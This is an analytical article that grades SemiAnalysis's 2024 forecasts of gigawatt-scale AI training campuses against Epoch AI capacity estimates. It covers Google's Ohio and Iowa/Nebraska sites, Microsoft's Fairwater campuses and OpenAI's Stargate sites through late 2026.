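# SemiAnalysis's 2024 forecast of gigawatt-scale AI training across several data centers, and how it turned out

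## What the report forecast and how it can be graded

*Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) forecast that Google would have gigawatt-scale groups of data center campuses by 2025 or 2026, that Microsoft and OpenAI would overtake Google, and that companies would spread the training of single models over several campuses. Developers train a large AI model on tens of thousands of specialised chips working together in data centers, and the industry measures a data center's size by the electrical power it can use. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In September 2024, a leading group of training chips needed roughly 150 MW.

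SemiAnalysis, founded by Dylan Patel, is a research company that covers the semiconductor and AI industries. It publishes a newsletter, does consulting, and sells "industry models", which are large workbooks of data and forecasts. The 2024 report draws on one of these workbooks, the *Datacenter Industry Model*. To build it, SemiAnalysis analysts track more than 5,000 individual data centers through property records, permits, power usage, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images, and estimate how much power each has and will have. Cloud companies, chip makers and investors buy the workbook, which is not included in a newsletter subscription.

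So the report is partly an advertisement for a product, and striking forecasts sell better. But customers who plan with the site-level numbers will notice when they are wrong. The firm still forecasts in the same way. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) used the workbook to predict more than 50 GW of new data center capacity worldwide in 2027.

### Training clusters in 2024

A training cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to train one model. The usual chip in 2024 was Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), and the largest clusters had about 100,000 of them. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) had described such a cluster three months earlier, with servers costing more than $4 billion. Each GPU draws 700 watts, the rest of its server adds about 575 watts per GPU, and storage and networking add another tenth. The cluster therefore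 needs around 150 MW of IT power, which is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone. No single building then had room for a new deployment of that size, so a "100,000-GPU cluster" generally meant several buildings on one campus.

Patel and Nishball estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 20,000 older chips in 90 to 100 days, and that a cluster of 100,000 H100s could have done the same training in four days. A gigawatt would power nearly seven such clusters.

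### The case for several campuses

Patel and colleagues argued that a single site could not keep up with this growth. Construction time, permits, regulation and power supply limit how fast one site can expand, and a company can get around some of those limits by building at several sites and connecting them. The argument depends heavily on construction speed, because a company that can build a gigawatt of capacity on one site about as fast as on three has much less reason to split a training run.

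SemiAnalysis considered Google well ahead. Google had already deployed more than a gigawatt of liquid-cooled TPUs, the AI chips it designs, while most other firms were only starting with liquid cooling. Its largest AI campuses were clustered in two regions, one in Ohio and one in Iowa and Nebraska. It had also trained an earlier model, Gemini 1 Ultra, across more than one data center.

SemiAnalysis supported this by comparing how much power Google and Microsoft used for overhead. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power, including cooling and other overhead, divided by its IT power, so a PUE of 1.1 means 10% overhead. Google's PUE in 2023 was 1.1. Published data gave 1.223 for the Arizona campus that held Microsoft's largest training cluster. But PUE understates overhead at air-cooled sites, because it counts the fans inside servers as computing equipment. SemiAnalysis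 estimated that fans use 15% or more of the power of an air-cooled H100 server, against less than 5% for a liquid-cooled one. Adjusting for the fans gives 1.44 for Microsoft (1.223 / 0.85) and 1.16 for Google (1.1 / 0.95). This matches SemiAnalysis's conclusion that Microsoft needed about 45% extra power for every watt that reached the chips, and Google about 15%. With 1 GW from the utility, Google could run about 870 MW of hardware and Microsoft about 690 MW.

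That comparison helps explain Google's lead in 2024. It is less useful for judging the later contest, because Microsoft's figure comes from an air-cooled campus in the desert and the new Microsoft and OpenAI campuses were to be liquid-cooled. Patel and colleagues expected the two companies to win with those new sites, some larger than any Google campus, and with more built by partners such as Oracle, Crusoe and CoreWeave. They wrote that the companies planned to connect the very large campuses and run giant training jobs across the country.

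### Seven forecasts

The public text contains seven forecasts that one can at least try to check.

1. Clusters of more than 300,000 GPUs were "in the works for 2025". This is vague. The authors named no owner and did not say whether the GPUs would share a site, and a purchase order could count as "in the works".
2. In 2025 Google would have the ability to carry out gigawatt-scale training runs across multiple campuses. The date is clear, but an ability is hard to observe. Outsiders can estimate the power. They cannot easily tell whether Google's network and software could have handled such a run, and Google never has to attempt one.
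3. Three Google campuses around Columbus, Ohio, would add up to 1 GW by the end of 2025. This has a place, a number and a deadline. Only the measure of power is missing.
4. Four Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska would form "a GW-scale AI training cluster by 2026", and the one in Lincoln, Nebraska, would become Google's largest individual site. "By 2026" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, "GW-scale" leaves some room below 1 GW, and the claim about Lincoln has no date.
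5. Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin would be larger than all of Google's Ohio sites combined, though building it out would "take some time". The comparison is clear enough, but with no deadline the forecast can hardly fail while Microsoft keeps building. Google's total in Ohio can grow in the meantime too.
6. Microsoft and OpenAI would be first to a "multi-GW computing system". There is no date here either, and "system" is the real difficulty. It could mean all the capacity the two companies use, or only chips that can train one model together.
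7. The industry was shifting back to asynchronous training. In synchronous training all the chips pool their results before any of them starts the next step, while in asynchronous training groups of chips run ahead and merge their work later. The authors offered this as a belief about what was already happening. They gave no date by which the shift would be complete and no share of training that would count as a shift, and the evidence is mostly inside the companies.

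Only the Ohio forecast comes close to being specific enough to settle a bet. Most of the others could be graded true on a generous reading or unresolved on a strict one, so a grade means little unless it states which reading was used.

The forecast is hard to grade partly because "cluster" can mean one site or several connected campuses. A year later, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) called Colossus 1, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company xAI, the largest fully operational "single-coherent cluster". It treated Google separately, as the master of training across several data centers. Whether xAI or Google had the largest cluster therefore depended on whether connected campuses counted as one.

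### What lies behind the paywall

The free part of the report ends at the heading "How OpenAI and Microsoft Plan to Beat Google", and only paying subscribers can read the details of that plan. Readers without a subscription can therefore grade the Google forecasts, which give named campuses and distances, in more detail than the Microsoft and OpenAI forecasts, which are limited to a few sentences in the introduction. If the paid section gave dates and megawatts for each site, grading those could make the report look more or less accurate.

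On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 2 October 2024, Dylan Patel predicted that the largest cluster in 2025 would have 300,000 to 500,000 GPUs, "depending on whether it's one site or many". Because the new chips would be two to three times as fast as H100s, he counted that as the equivalent of a million H100s by the end of the year. For 2026, he predicted a one-gigawatt site within a Microsoft network of five locations totaling "easily north of 2-3 gigawatts". As indirect evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train across sites, he cited more than $10 billion of deals with fiber companies and permits to dig between certain data centers. He gave no figure when asked how much efficiency such training would lose.

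He gave these answers in conversation and called "one cluster" a "wishy-washy definition". They are still more precise than the free text on Microsoft and OpenAI, so they help clarify what the written forecasts meant.

### Measures of power and computing

The report doesn't specify whether the gigawatts in Ohio or in Iowa and Nebraska are IT power or facility power, but they are probably IT power. The firm's workbook counts IT power, and Patel and colleagues explicitly gave the capacity of one Google site in Iowa as IT capacity. Patel's arithmetic on the podcast also suggests IT power. He put an H100 at 1,200 to 1,400 watts "all-in", which is about what Patel and Nishball's breakdown of IT power gives, with no allowance for cooling the building.

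Companies are no clearer about what their power figures measure. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity grew from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to about 1.9 GW a year later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI, treats those figures as "most likely" IT power in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Its estimates are the main public check on forecasts like these.

Three more distinctions affect the grades:

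- Operational capacity is power that finished buildings can already draw, and planned capacity is what a company means to have in the end. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic has 1,037 MW of operational IT power and 1,925 MW planned for 2028.
- Capacity is also not consumption. Because of idle time and maintenance, average use is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI.
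- An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity: the number of H100s that would match a group of chips. Epoch AI takes the chips' peak 8-bit operations per second and divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the figure for one H100. This compares data sheets, and actual training speed can differ.

The last of these matters for the forecast of 300,000 GPUs. At the end of 2025, the site that Oracle and OpenAI use in Abilene, Texas, had about 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs. That is about a third of the forecast number of chips, but it is equivalent to 255,000 H100s.

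### How Epoch AI estimates capacity

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data center indicates roughly how much computing happens inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses this relationship to estimate power. Researchers find a site through news, permits or satellite images, then identify the type of cooling unit and count the units and their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates each unit's cooling capacity from the number and size of its fans. The researchers multiply that capacity by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat that does not come from the computers, which gives IT power. They then multiply IT power by a "peak PUE", the ratio of facility power capacity to IT power capacity, to get facility power. Their default is 1.2 for the large cloud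 companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Peak PUE is higher than the average PUE that companies publish because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and used its model to estimate 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons per minute, converts to about 212 MW. When researchers know the number and type of chips, they calculate power from those instead, a method they trust more. Backup generator permits and company statements provide further checks.

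The agreement is not always so close. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The group expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 800 MW means the true value is probably between about 570 and 1,120 MW. An estimate 10% below 1 GW would therefore be weak evidence that a forecast of "1 GW" was wrong.

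Epoch AI mostly tracks data centers that started up in 2024 or later, so it can leave out older Google buildings that SemiAnalysis counted. It generally treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data center, so anyone grading a regional group has to add up several entries. The buildings in an entry "may or may not be networked together", so the data can show how much power exists but not whether anyone trains one model with all of it.

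### One site, two grades

Whether Abilene met the forecast depends on whether IT power or facility power is counted. Patel had named it on the podcast among the sites going up for Microsoft and OpenAI. To count as the single gigawatt site he forecast, it had to reach a gigawatt in 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists eight buildings of 103 MW each, or 824 MW of IT power, as of November 2026, which is almost a fifth short. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) gives the completed site, with the same buildings and chips, as 1.2 GW of facility power, which is well over a gigawatt.

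The grade can also depend on whether inferred capacity counts. Oracle confirmed in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI inferred from the pace of earlier construction that the last two were operational by November. At Epoch's estimate of 147 MW of facility power per building, the six confirmed buildings total 882 MW, so the forecast would miss on either measure if only confirmed capacity counted.

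The gap between the measures is smaller for Google's campuses because their overhead is lower. Epoch AI's *Google New Albany* and *Google Columbus* put those two campuses at 333 MW and 216 MW of IT power at the end of 2025, the deadline for the Ohio forecast. Together, that is 549 MW of IT power, or about 660 MW of facility power at the default ratio.

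## Google's campuses in Ohio and in Iowa and Nebraska

Google probably missed the forecast of 1 GW in Ohio by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the three campuses around Columbus had about 690 MW of IT power. The four campuses in Iowa and Nebraska came closer, passing 1 GW around the middle of 2026 if the older buildings at Council Bluffs, Iowa, are counted.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of IT power in megawatts. The latest figures date from updates between August and October 2026.

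| Campus | End of 2025 | Latest | Recent and coming buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Albany | 333 | 333 | Fifth building almost finished in May 2026 |
| Columbus | 216 | 303 | Fourth opened in May 2026, fifth expected in July 2027 |
| Lancaster | 137 | 137 | Second opened in October 2025 |
| **Ohio** | **686** | **773** | |
| Papillion | 237 | 237 | Two more under construction |
| Omaha | 158 | 237 | Third opened around June 2026 |
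| Council Bluffs, eastern part | 158 | 237 | Third in operation by July 2026 |
| Lincoln | 0 | 141 | First opened in May 2026, second expected in October 2027 |
| **Iowa and Nebraska** | **553** | **852** | |
| **Both regions** | **1,239** | **1,625** | |

### Ohio

The free text of the 2024 forecast names only one of the three Ohio campuses, New Albany, but the other two are easy to identify. Axios' *Google to build new data centers in Central Ohio* (2023) reported that Google was adding data centers in Columbus and Lancaster, partly for AI. Google later announced more money for "three data center campuses" in central Ohio, and Butler Eagle's *Google to invest another $2.3 billion into Ohio data centers* lists the same three. Google has since begun a fourth campus, also in New Albany. Its only building should be finished by June 2027, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's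 Central Ohio AI Cluster* (2026), which is too late for the forecast's 2025 deadline.

The Ohio campuses grew quickly, from 277 MW at the end of 2024 to 686 MW a year later. Three buildings that opened in October 2025 account for 266 MW of the increase. Columbus and New Albany each opened one in the first half of the month, and Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* dates that campus's second building to the end of the month.

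At Epoch's default ratio, 686 MW of IT power means about 823 MW of facility power, so Ohio was below 1 GW by either measure. The default ratio favors Google, since Measured AI lists lower average PUEs for 2024, 1.07 for New Albany and 1.06 for Columbus, although the ratio at peak load would be higher than these averages.

New Albany's fifth building may have opened since. A satellite image from May 2026 showed all its cooling towers in place and only light work around it, and Epoch AI estimated that it needed three more months. But Epoch still counted four buildings when it updated its figures in mid-September. Residents had complained about fan noise from the campus, and Google had promised to take down and rebuild cooling towers there between June and August 2026.

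New Albany's last three buildings added 77 to 111 MW each. A fifth building of similar size would bring Ohio to roughly 850–880 MW of IT power, or just over 1 GW of facility power. The region would then reach 1 GW of IT power about a year and a half late, around mid-2027, when the fifth Columbus building and the fourth campus are due.

Epoch probably didn't underestimate Ohio's power by enough for the forecast to have been right. For Ohio to have had 1 GW of IT power at the deadline, the true total would have to be 1.46 times Epoch's estimate. If Epoch's errors follow a log-normal distribution, with 80% of estimates within a factor of 1.4, and all three campuses are off by the same proportion, the chance of an underestimate that large is about 8%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the chance is about 1%. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because Epoch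 applies one cooling model to similar Google buildings. For Ohio to have had 1 GW of facility power, the true total would only have to be 1.22 times the estimate, and the chance of that is between 10% and 25%.

Epoch AI has also compared its cooling model with other evidence, such as known numbers of chips. The model's largest underestimate was 77% of the reference value. If it underestimated all three campuses by that much, Ohio's total IT power would be 891 MW, still below 1 GW.

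### Counting cloud computing

SemiAnalysis's own later estimate would make the Ohio forecast correct. At the start of 2026, the firm released a video ranking the largest AI data centers. In it, the firm put Google's Columbus-area sites above 1 GW, with about 500 MW of that for AI, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026).

Measured AI gives almost the same two figures, and so does Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech*, which also applies them to the Omaha area. SemiAnalysis is in effect the main source for the success of its own forecast, because Neowin drew on SemiAnalysis, and Measured AI's numbers match so closely that they probably have the same origin.

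The sites do more than AI work. Google's Ohio data centers also run search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube, and a Google Cloud region opened in Columbus in 2022. SemiAnalysis counts all of this and then estimates how much of the total is for AI. Epoch leaves out most older buildings but treats all the IT power in the newer ones as AI capacity. Epoch's total is therefore lower, but its AI figure is higher, at 686 MW compared with SemiAnalysis's estimate of about 500 MW.

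Leaving out cloud computing probably explains some, but not all, of the gap between the totals. Epoch's 686 MW already includes any cloud servers in the newer buildings. It omits the older buildings, but there aren't many of those. Measured AI counts six operating buildings at New Albany, while Epoch counts four. The two extra buildings would together need 314 MW to bring Ohio to 1 GW. Cleanview, a company that tracks data center projects, lists 37 MW for a New Albany building that opened in 2021, and even Google's newest building there has only about 111 MW.

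The rest of the gap must come from higher estimates for the same buildings, or from computing outside the three campuses. Cleanview lists 286 MW at Columbus by the end of 2025, a third more than Epoch's estimate, and 151 MW at Lancaster. New Albany would then have needed 563 MW for the region to reach 1 GW. The two operating buildings there that Cleanview gives figures for have 37 and 75 MW, so the other four would have had to average about 113 MW. That is possible, but high for buildings of this kind.

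Figures from the local utility, AEP, also make a gigawatt for Google alone look high. AEP put the load of all data centers in central Ohio at about 600 MW in 2024, according to Measured AI. If data centers typically draw 60–80% of their capacity, that implies a combined capacity of 750–1,000 MW for all companies in the area. Google alone would have had to exceed that total a year later. The area was growing fast, so this is only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

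Google describes these sites in dollars, so its statements don't establish their power capacity. Google's *Iowa* reports more than $20 billion of investment in that state since 2007, and Measured AI reports a similar sum for Ohio since 2019. In Epoch's cost model, land and construction cost $12 billion per gigawatt, and servers and networks cost another $26 billion. At those prices, $20 billion would pay for about 530 MW of fully equipped data centers, or nearly 1.7 GW without the servers and networks.

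Whether the Ohio forecast came true depends mainly on what the gigawatt was meant to include. Patel and colleagues introduced it as a further part of Google's "massive TPU footprint", and most readers would have taken it to mean capacity for AI. On that reading the forecast failed, because even SemiAnalysis's later estimate is only half a gigawatt. It came true only if ordinary cloud computing counts and SemiAnalysis's total is right.

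### Iowa and Nebraska

Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion are about 15 miles apart, and Lincoln is about 50 miles away. The forecast did include older buildings here. Patel and colleagues counted close to 300 MW in the western part of Council Bluffs, but noted that much of it served traditional workloads. Cleanview also lists 300 MW for the western part, while Epoch excludes that part.

With those 300 MW, the region had 853 MW of IT power at the end of 2025. Lincoln's first building brought it to 994 MW in May 2026. Omaha's third building took it past 1 GW around the end of June, though Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* infers the building's opening from how little work remained in mid-May. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* confirms another building in July, which brought the total to 1,152 MW.

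If "by 2026" means during the year, the forecast was therefore right. It was less clearly right if the phrase means before the year began. Google then had 853 MW of IT power, or about 1,020 MW of facility power, which could count as "GW-scale", but the forecast was for all four campuses combined, and Lincoln had nothing in operation yet.

Cleanview's figures fit the early deadline better. They total about 1,020 MW at the end of 2025, excluding a third eastern building at Council Bluffs. Cleanview dates that building to 2025, but Epoch's evidence is better: three of the building's seven cooling towers were still under construction in January 2026. Nearly all the difference between the two totals comes from Papillion, where Cleanview lists 405 MW and Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* lists 237 MW. *Google Papillion* covers only the three buildings of an expansion that began in 2020, while Cleanview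 includes an older 59 MW building and gives higher figures for the others.

Cleanview doesn't specify whether its capacities are IT power or facility power, so its total doesn't prove that the region had a gigawatt of computing hardware. Its founder was also more cautious in the fall of 2025, writing in *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* that the four sites "will soon have about 1 GW".

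Without western Council Bluffs, the region had only 553 MW at the start of 2026, clearly short of a "GW-scale AI training cluster". By July it had 852 MW of IT power and about 1,020 MW of facility power. Given Epoch's error range and the vagueness of "GW-scale", a 15% shortfall in IT power is too small to make the forecast wrong. It is fairest to say that the forecast came true in mid-2026, and it was considerably better than the one for Ohio.

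Dates inferred from satellite images are also uncertain. Epoch dates the first Omaha building to April 2024, but in November 2024 Gonzalez (2024) reported in the *Nebraska Examiner* that the site had become operational "within the past few months", so Epoch's date may be a little early. If its Ohio date is also too early, some of the capacity would move from October 2025 into 2026, and the forecast's miss there would be larger.

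### Lincoln

Lincoln is still far from being Google's largest site. Epoch AI's *Google Lincoln* lists it at 141 MW, the least of the four campuses in its region and less than half of New Albany's power. The second building should double that to 283 MW in October 2027, when Columbus should have 386 MW. Council Bluffs is larger still, with about 540 MW, if its two parts count as one site. The Google site with the most computing capacity in Epoch AI's data is the northern campus at Pryor, Oklahoma, which has the equivalent of 637,000 H100s, compared with Lincoln's 198,000.

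The forecast had no date, so it could still come true. Lincoln's first building has almost twice the capacity of a typical building at Omaha. Google's land-use application splits construction into seven phases, and Cleanview already lists a planned fifth building of 156 MW. Five buildings of about that size would total 700–780 MW, more than Council Bluffs has now. But so far only two are built or under construction, and other campuses are growing as well. Google's representatives had also named a different place in 2022, saying that the Omaha metropolitan area would have the company's largest operational presence in the country, according to *Google Announces Nebraska Growth Plan That Includes New Northwest Omaha Data Center* (Gonzalez, 2022).

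### A gigawatt training run in 2025

The forecast that Google would be able to do gigawatt-scale training runs in 2025 holds up better than the one for Ohio, at least on power. By Epoch's figures, the two regions together passed 1 GW of IT power at the beginning of October 2025 and ended the year at 1,239 MW. SemiAnalysis's narrower count of AI capacity gives a similar total, with about 500 MW in Ohio and, in Neowin's list, more than 500 MW around Omaha.

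Neither region had a gigawatt alone, however. Iowa and Nebraska together had 853 MW, even counting all of western Council Bluffs. A gigawatt training run would have had to link campuses more than 1,000 km apart, but Patel and colleagues described Google's software as splitting training among campuses within one region. They mentioned linking Ohio with Iowa and Nebraska only as something Google could do later. The run would also have used about four-fifths of the capacity that Epoch counts in the two regions, leaving little for other training or for serving users.

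A gigawatt of Google's hardware also included chips of very different ages. Papillion and eastern Council Bluffs now each have 237 MW of IT power, but Papillion's older TPUs are equivalent to about 101,000 H100s, and the newer ones at eastern Council Bluffs to about 339,000. At the end of 2025, the chips in both regions together were equivalent to about 1.03 million H100s.

Google thus had enough power for a gigawatt training run in the last three months of 2025, but only across two distant regions. The forecast was wrong if it referred to a run within one region, but if any set of campuses counts, Google met at least the power requirement.

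## Whether Microsoft and OpenAI overtook Google

Microsoft and OpenAI now use individual campuses larger than any of Google's. It isn't clear that they have more capacity overall, and they don't yet have the multi-gigawatt system that SemiAnalysis forecast. The two companies also began working less closely together soon after the forecast, and the largest campus OpenAI uses today has chips owned by Oracle.

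### What Patel expected in October 2024

In his podcast interview, Patel also said he believed that Microsoft, OpenAI and their partners had at least five clusters under way, each with 100,000 of Nvidia's new GB200 chips. He estimated that each GB200 would draw about 2,000 watts all-in, so 500,000 of them would need about a gigawatt, which he expected to be online in 2025. The sites he mentioned included Microsoft's campuses in Wisconsin and Arizona, the Oracle and Crusoe campus in Abilene, and a former cryptocurrency mine elsewhere in Texas, where OpenAI was to use capacity from CoreWeave.

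The plan depended on money that OpenAI didn't have. Patel thought OpenAI would need to raise $50–100 billion to pay for the clusters planned for 2025. Meanwhile, Microsoft was signing the deals and carrying the credit risk.

More than a gigawatt came online in 2025, but probably not in the form Patel described. OpenAI's disclosed capacity grew by about 1.3 GW that year. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene and Microsoft's new Atlanta campus together had 527 MW of IT power at the end of the year. Even if OpenAI used all of that, most of its new capacity was at other sites.

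### The "Big Pause"

When SemiAnalysis published its forecast, Microsoft had already stopped signing new data center leases. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) dates the freeze to the middle of 2024. Microsoft's share of the capacity that the largest cloud companies had leased in advance fell from a peak of more than 60% to below 25% by November 2025. Microsoft also dropped non-binding agreements for several gigawatts and slowed its own construction. SemiAnalysis estimates that it paused over 3.5 GW in total that it would otherwise have built by 2028. Oracle, Meta, Google and other competitors took the sites it gave up. SemiAnalysis called Microsoft's pullback the "Big Pause" and says it alerted clients in late 2024, but the free portion of the September forecast has no hint of it.

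In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate, a $500 billion program of AI data centers. A year earlier, there had been rumors of a $100 billion Microsoft project for OpenAI, also called Stargate. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe that Microsoft meant to build it in Wisconsin and lost the project largely because construction there was too slow.

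Epoch AI's dates support that explanation. Microsoft took 33 months from clearing land in Wisconsin to opening its first 369 MW, while Abilene had 412 MW running after 24 months. Microsoft also had reasons not to want all of OpenAI's business. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI would have accounted for nearly half the revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, within a few years, at lower margins than Azure usually earns.

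During 2025 OpenAI signed large contracts directly with Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google, though SemiAnalysis had forecast that Microsoft and OpenAI would overtake Google's infrastructure. The Oracle contracts alone were worth more than $420 billion.

By November 2025, Microsoft was again leasing, building and renting whatever capacity it could get quickly, and it had a new agreement with OpenAI. According to SemiAnalysis at the time, Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models and custom chip designs, and would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until some time between 2030 and 2032. Microsoft was also training its own models. It remained a major supplier to OpenAI, although OpenAI no longer got nearly all its computing through Microsoft.

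### Abilene and the rest of Stargate

Crusoe, which built the Abilene campus, started clearing land in May 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the first building began full operation in late September 2025 and the second in late December, for a total of 206 MW of IT power. Two more buildings followed around May 2026 and another two by September 10. The last two followed probably around November 1, bringing the campus to 824 MW. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

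The November date could be too early. In April 2026, Epoch AI counted four buildings as operational because they looked finished. Oracle then posted that only 200 MW was running, and Epoch moved the opening of the third and fourth buildings to late May.

OpenAI also dropped a plan to make Abilene much larger. Oracle (2025) mentioned a possible 600 MW expansion nearby in a September 2025 fact sheet and expected the campus to become the world's largest "supercluster". Epoch AI puts the planned total at 2.1 GW of facility power, compared with 1.2 GW for the eight existing buildings. By April 2026, OpenAI had decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft, which had lost the contract for the original campus, had made a deal with Crusoe for the adjacent 900 MW site. That expansion should open in late 2027.

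Most of Stargate is still under construction. Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025) reported about 7 GW of planned capacity within three years. As of April 2026, seven US sites, including Abilene, were planned to reach a total of more than 9 GW of facility power by 2029. Abilene's 1.2 GW is about an eighth of that, and none of the other six sites had opened any capacity by April. Epoch AI expected the next large opening, in Shackelford County, Texas, around the start of 2027.

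Some of this capacity is still years away, including the New Mexico site that OpenAI and Oracle announced in September 2025. Cleanview reported no vertical construction there as of April 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes structural work on the main buildings by June, with no finished roofs. It projects 1,750 MW of IT power for the end of 2028, a year after the construction end date in a stormwater permit. Epoch added the extra year based on the state of the site, and the developers have not announced such a delay.

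### Microsoft's Fairwater campuses

Microsoft calls its new generation of training sites Fairwater. The standard design pairs a 48 MW building for storage and ordinary processors with a two-story GPU building of about 300 MW, which has room for more than 150,000 GB200s. SemiAnalysis describes the Wisconsin campus as fully dedicated to OpenAI, but Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as likely users of the two Fairwater campuses.

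The campus near Atlanta opened first. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates 321 MW of IT power from October 2025 and 636 MW from June 2026, when a second pair of buildings opened. For about ten weeks in late 2025, Atlanta had the most computing capacity of any data center Epoch tracks. Google's campus in Papillion had ranked first in August 2024, but xAI's Colossus 1 passed it within days of SemiAnalysis's forecast.

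Patel and colleagues were right that some of the new campuses would be larger than any Google campus of 2024. Google's largest campuses had about 300 MW that year, and Atlanta and Abilene now each have more than twice that. Both are also larger than Google's Council Bluffs campus is now, even counting its older buildings.

The forecast that Microsoft's Wisconsin campus would exceed all of Google's Ohio sites combined has not come true yet, but it is on course. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates the opening to April 16, 2026, based on a post by Microsoft, and puts the campus at 369 MW, less than half of Google's 773 MW in Ohio. A second Wisconsin building should bring the campus to 737 MW in February 2027, which would still be below Google's 773 MW.

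Microsoft's Wisconsin site should overtake Google's Ohio sites with its next nine buildings, which Epoch expects in May 2028. These average about 170 MW each and would raise the Wisconsin total to 2,263 MW. If Google's Ohio sites reach 1 GW around mid-2027, as their construction suggests, Microsoft would need only two of the nine buildings to pass that level, and perhaps a few more if Google keeps building.

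The date is much less certain than the outcome. Epoch assumes all nine buildings will take two years from the grading work it saw in May 2026. SemiAnalysis expected the power lines for the full expansion no earlier than mid-2027. The campus is also behind an earlier plan by MISO, the regional grid operator, which had planned for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load there in 2026, four times the IT power that has opened.

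### The first gigawatt site

Patel correctly forecast a single gigawatt site in 2026, but the first ones belonged to other companies. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of IT power in megawatts for the five largest sites and Wisconsin.

| Site | Chip owner | End of 2025 | End of June 2026 | Latest | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 239 | 946 | 1,246 | 1,531 (2027) |
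| New Carlisle | Amazon | 626 | 910 | 1,037 | 1,925 (2028) |
| Abilene | Oracle | 206 | 412 | 824 | 824 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 76 | 368 | 676 | 1,022 (2028) |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 321 | 636 | 636 | 636 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 0 | 369 | 369 | 2,263 (2028) |

Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana was probably the first site to pass 1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates this to October 19, 2026, when two more buildings opened. Colossus 2 in Memphis is the second large site of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI. Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW on November 6. Epoch AI's newest overview, which includes an expansion of Meta's Prometheus dated to November 30, puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, making it the largest known site today.

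The order is not certain. The October date for New Carlisle comes from a rule of thumb about how long buildings take to open after their roofs are complete. The higher figure for Colossus 2 might partly be a better estimate of existing capacity, and 946 MW was already within 6% of a gigawatt. But New Carlisle also comes first by facility power. At Epoch's default ratio for large cloud companies, its 910 MW of IT power in March 2026 meant about 1,090 MW in total. Colossus 2 had 490 MW of IT power in early April and didn't pass a gigawatt of facility power until around June.

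Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.48 million H100s, against 818,000 at New Carlisle, because the Amazon Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle do less computing per watt. Anthropic uses New Carlisle and, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, has also used Colossus 2 since June 2026.

Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, consists of tents, rented space and ordinary data center buildings. In *Meta Prometheus*, Epoch AI projects that the site won't reach a gigawatt of IT power until 2028.

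Well before any site reached a gigawatt, SemiAnalysis had changed its view of who would get there first. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt data center in the title of their report on xAI. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) wrote in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX may be the fastest data center builder in the world, with 3.6 GW under construction.

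### A multi-gigawatt computing system

Whether Microsoft and OpenAI have a "multi-GW computing system" depends on which sites count as part of it. The table adds up the latest estimates of IT power. Two gigawatts is the minimum for "multi-GW" here.

| Sites counted | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta and Wisconsin | 1,005 |
| Both Fairwater campuses and Abilene | 1,829 |
| The same, plus Arizona and CoreWeave's Texas site | about 2,200–2,300 |
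| Google's Ohio, Iowa and Nebraska campuses | 1,625 |
| The same, plus western Council Bluffs | about 1,925 |

The figures for Arizona and the CoreWeave site are rough. SemiAnalysis estimates that Microsoft has about 130,000 GPUs in Arizona, some older and some newer, which would need 160–260 MW at Patel's figures of 1,200 to 2,000 watts each. Patel expected the CoreWeave site to deliver 180–200 MW to its chips. With both included, the total is at the low end of the 2–3 GW he predicted across five locations in 2026.

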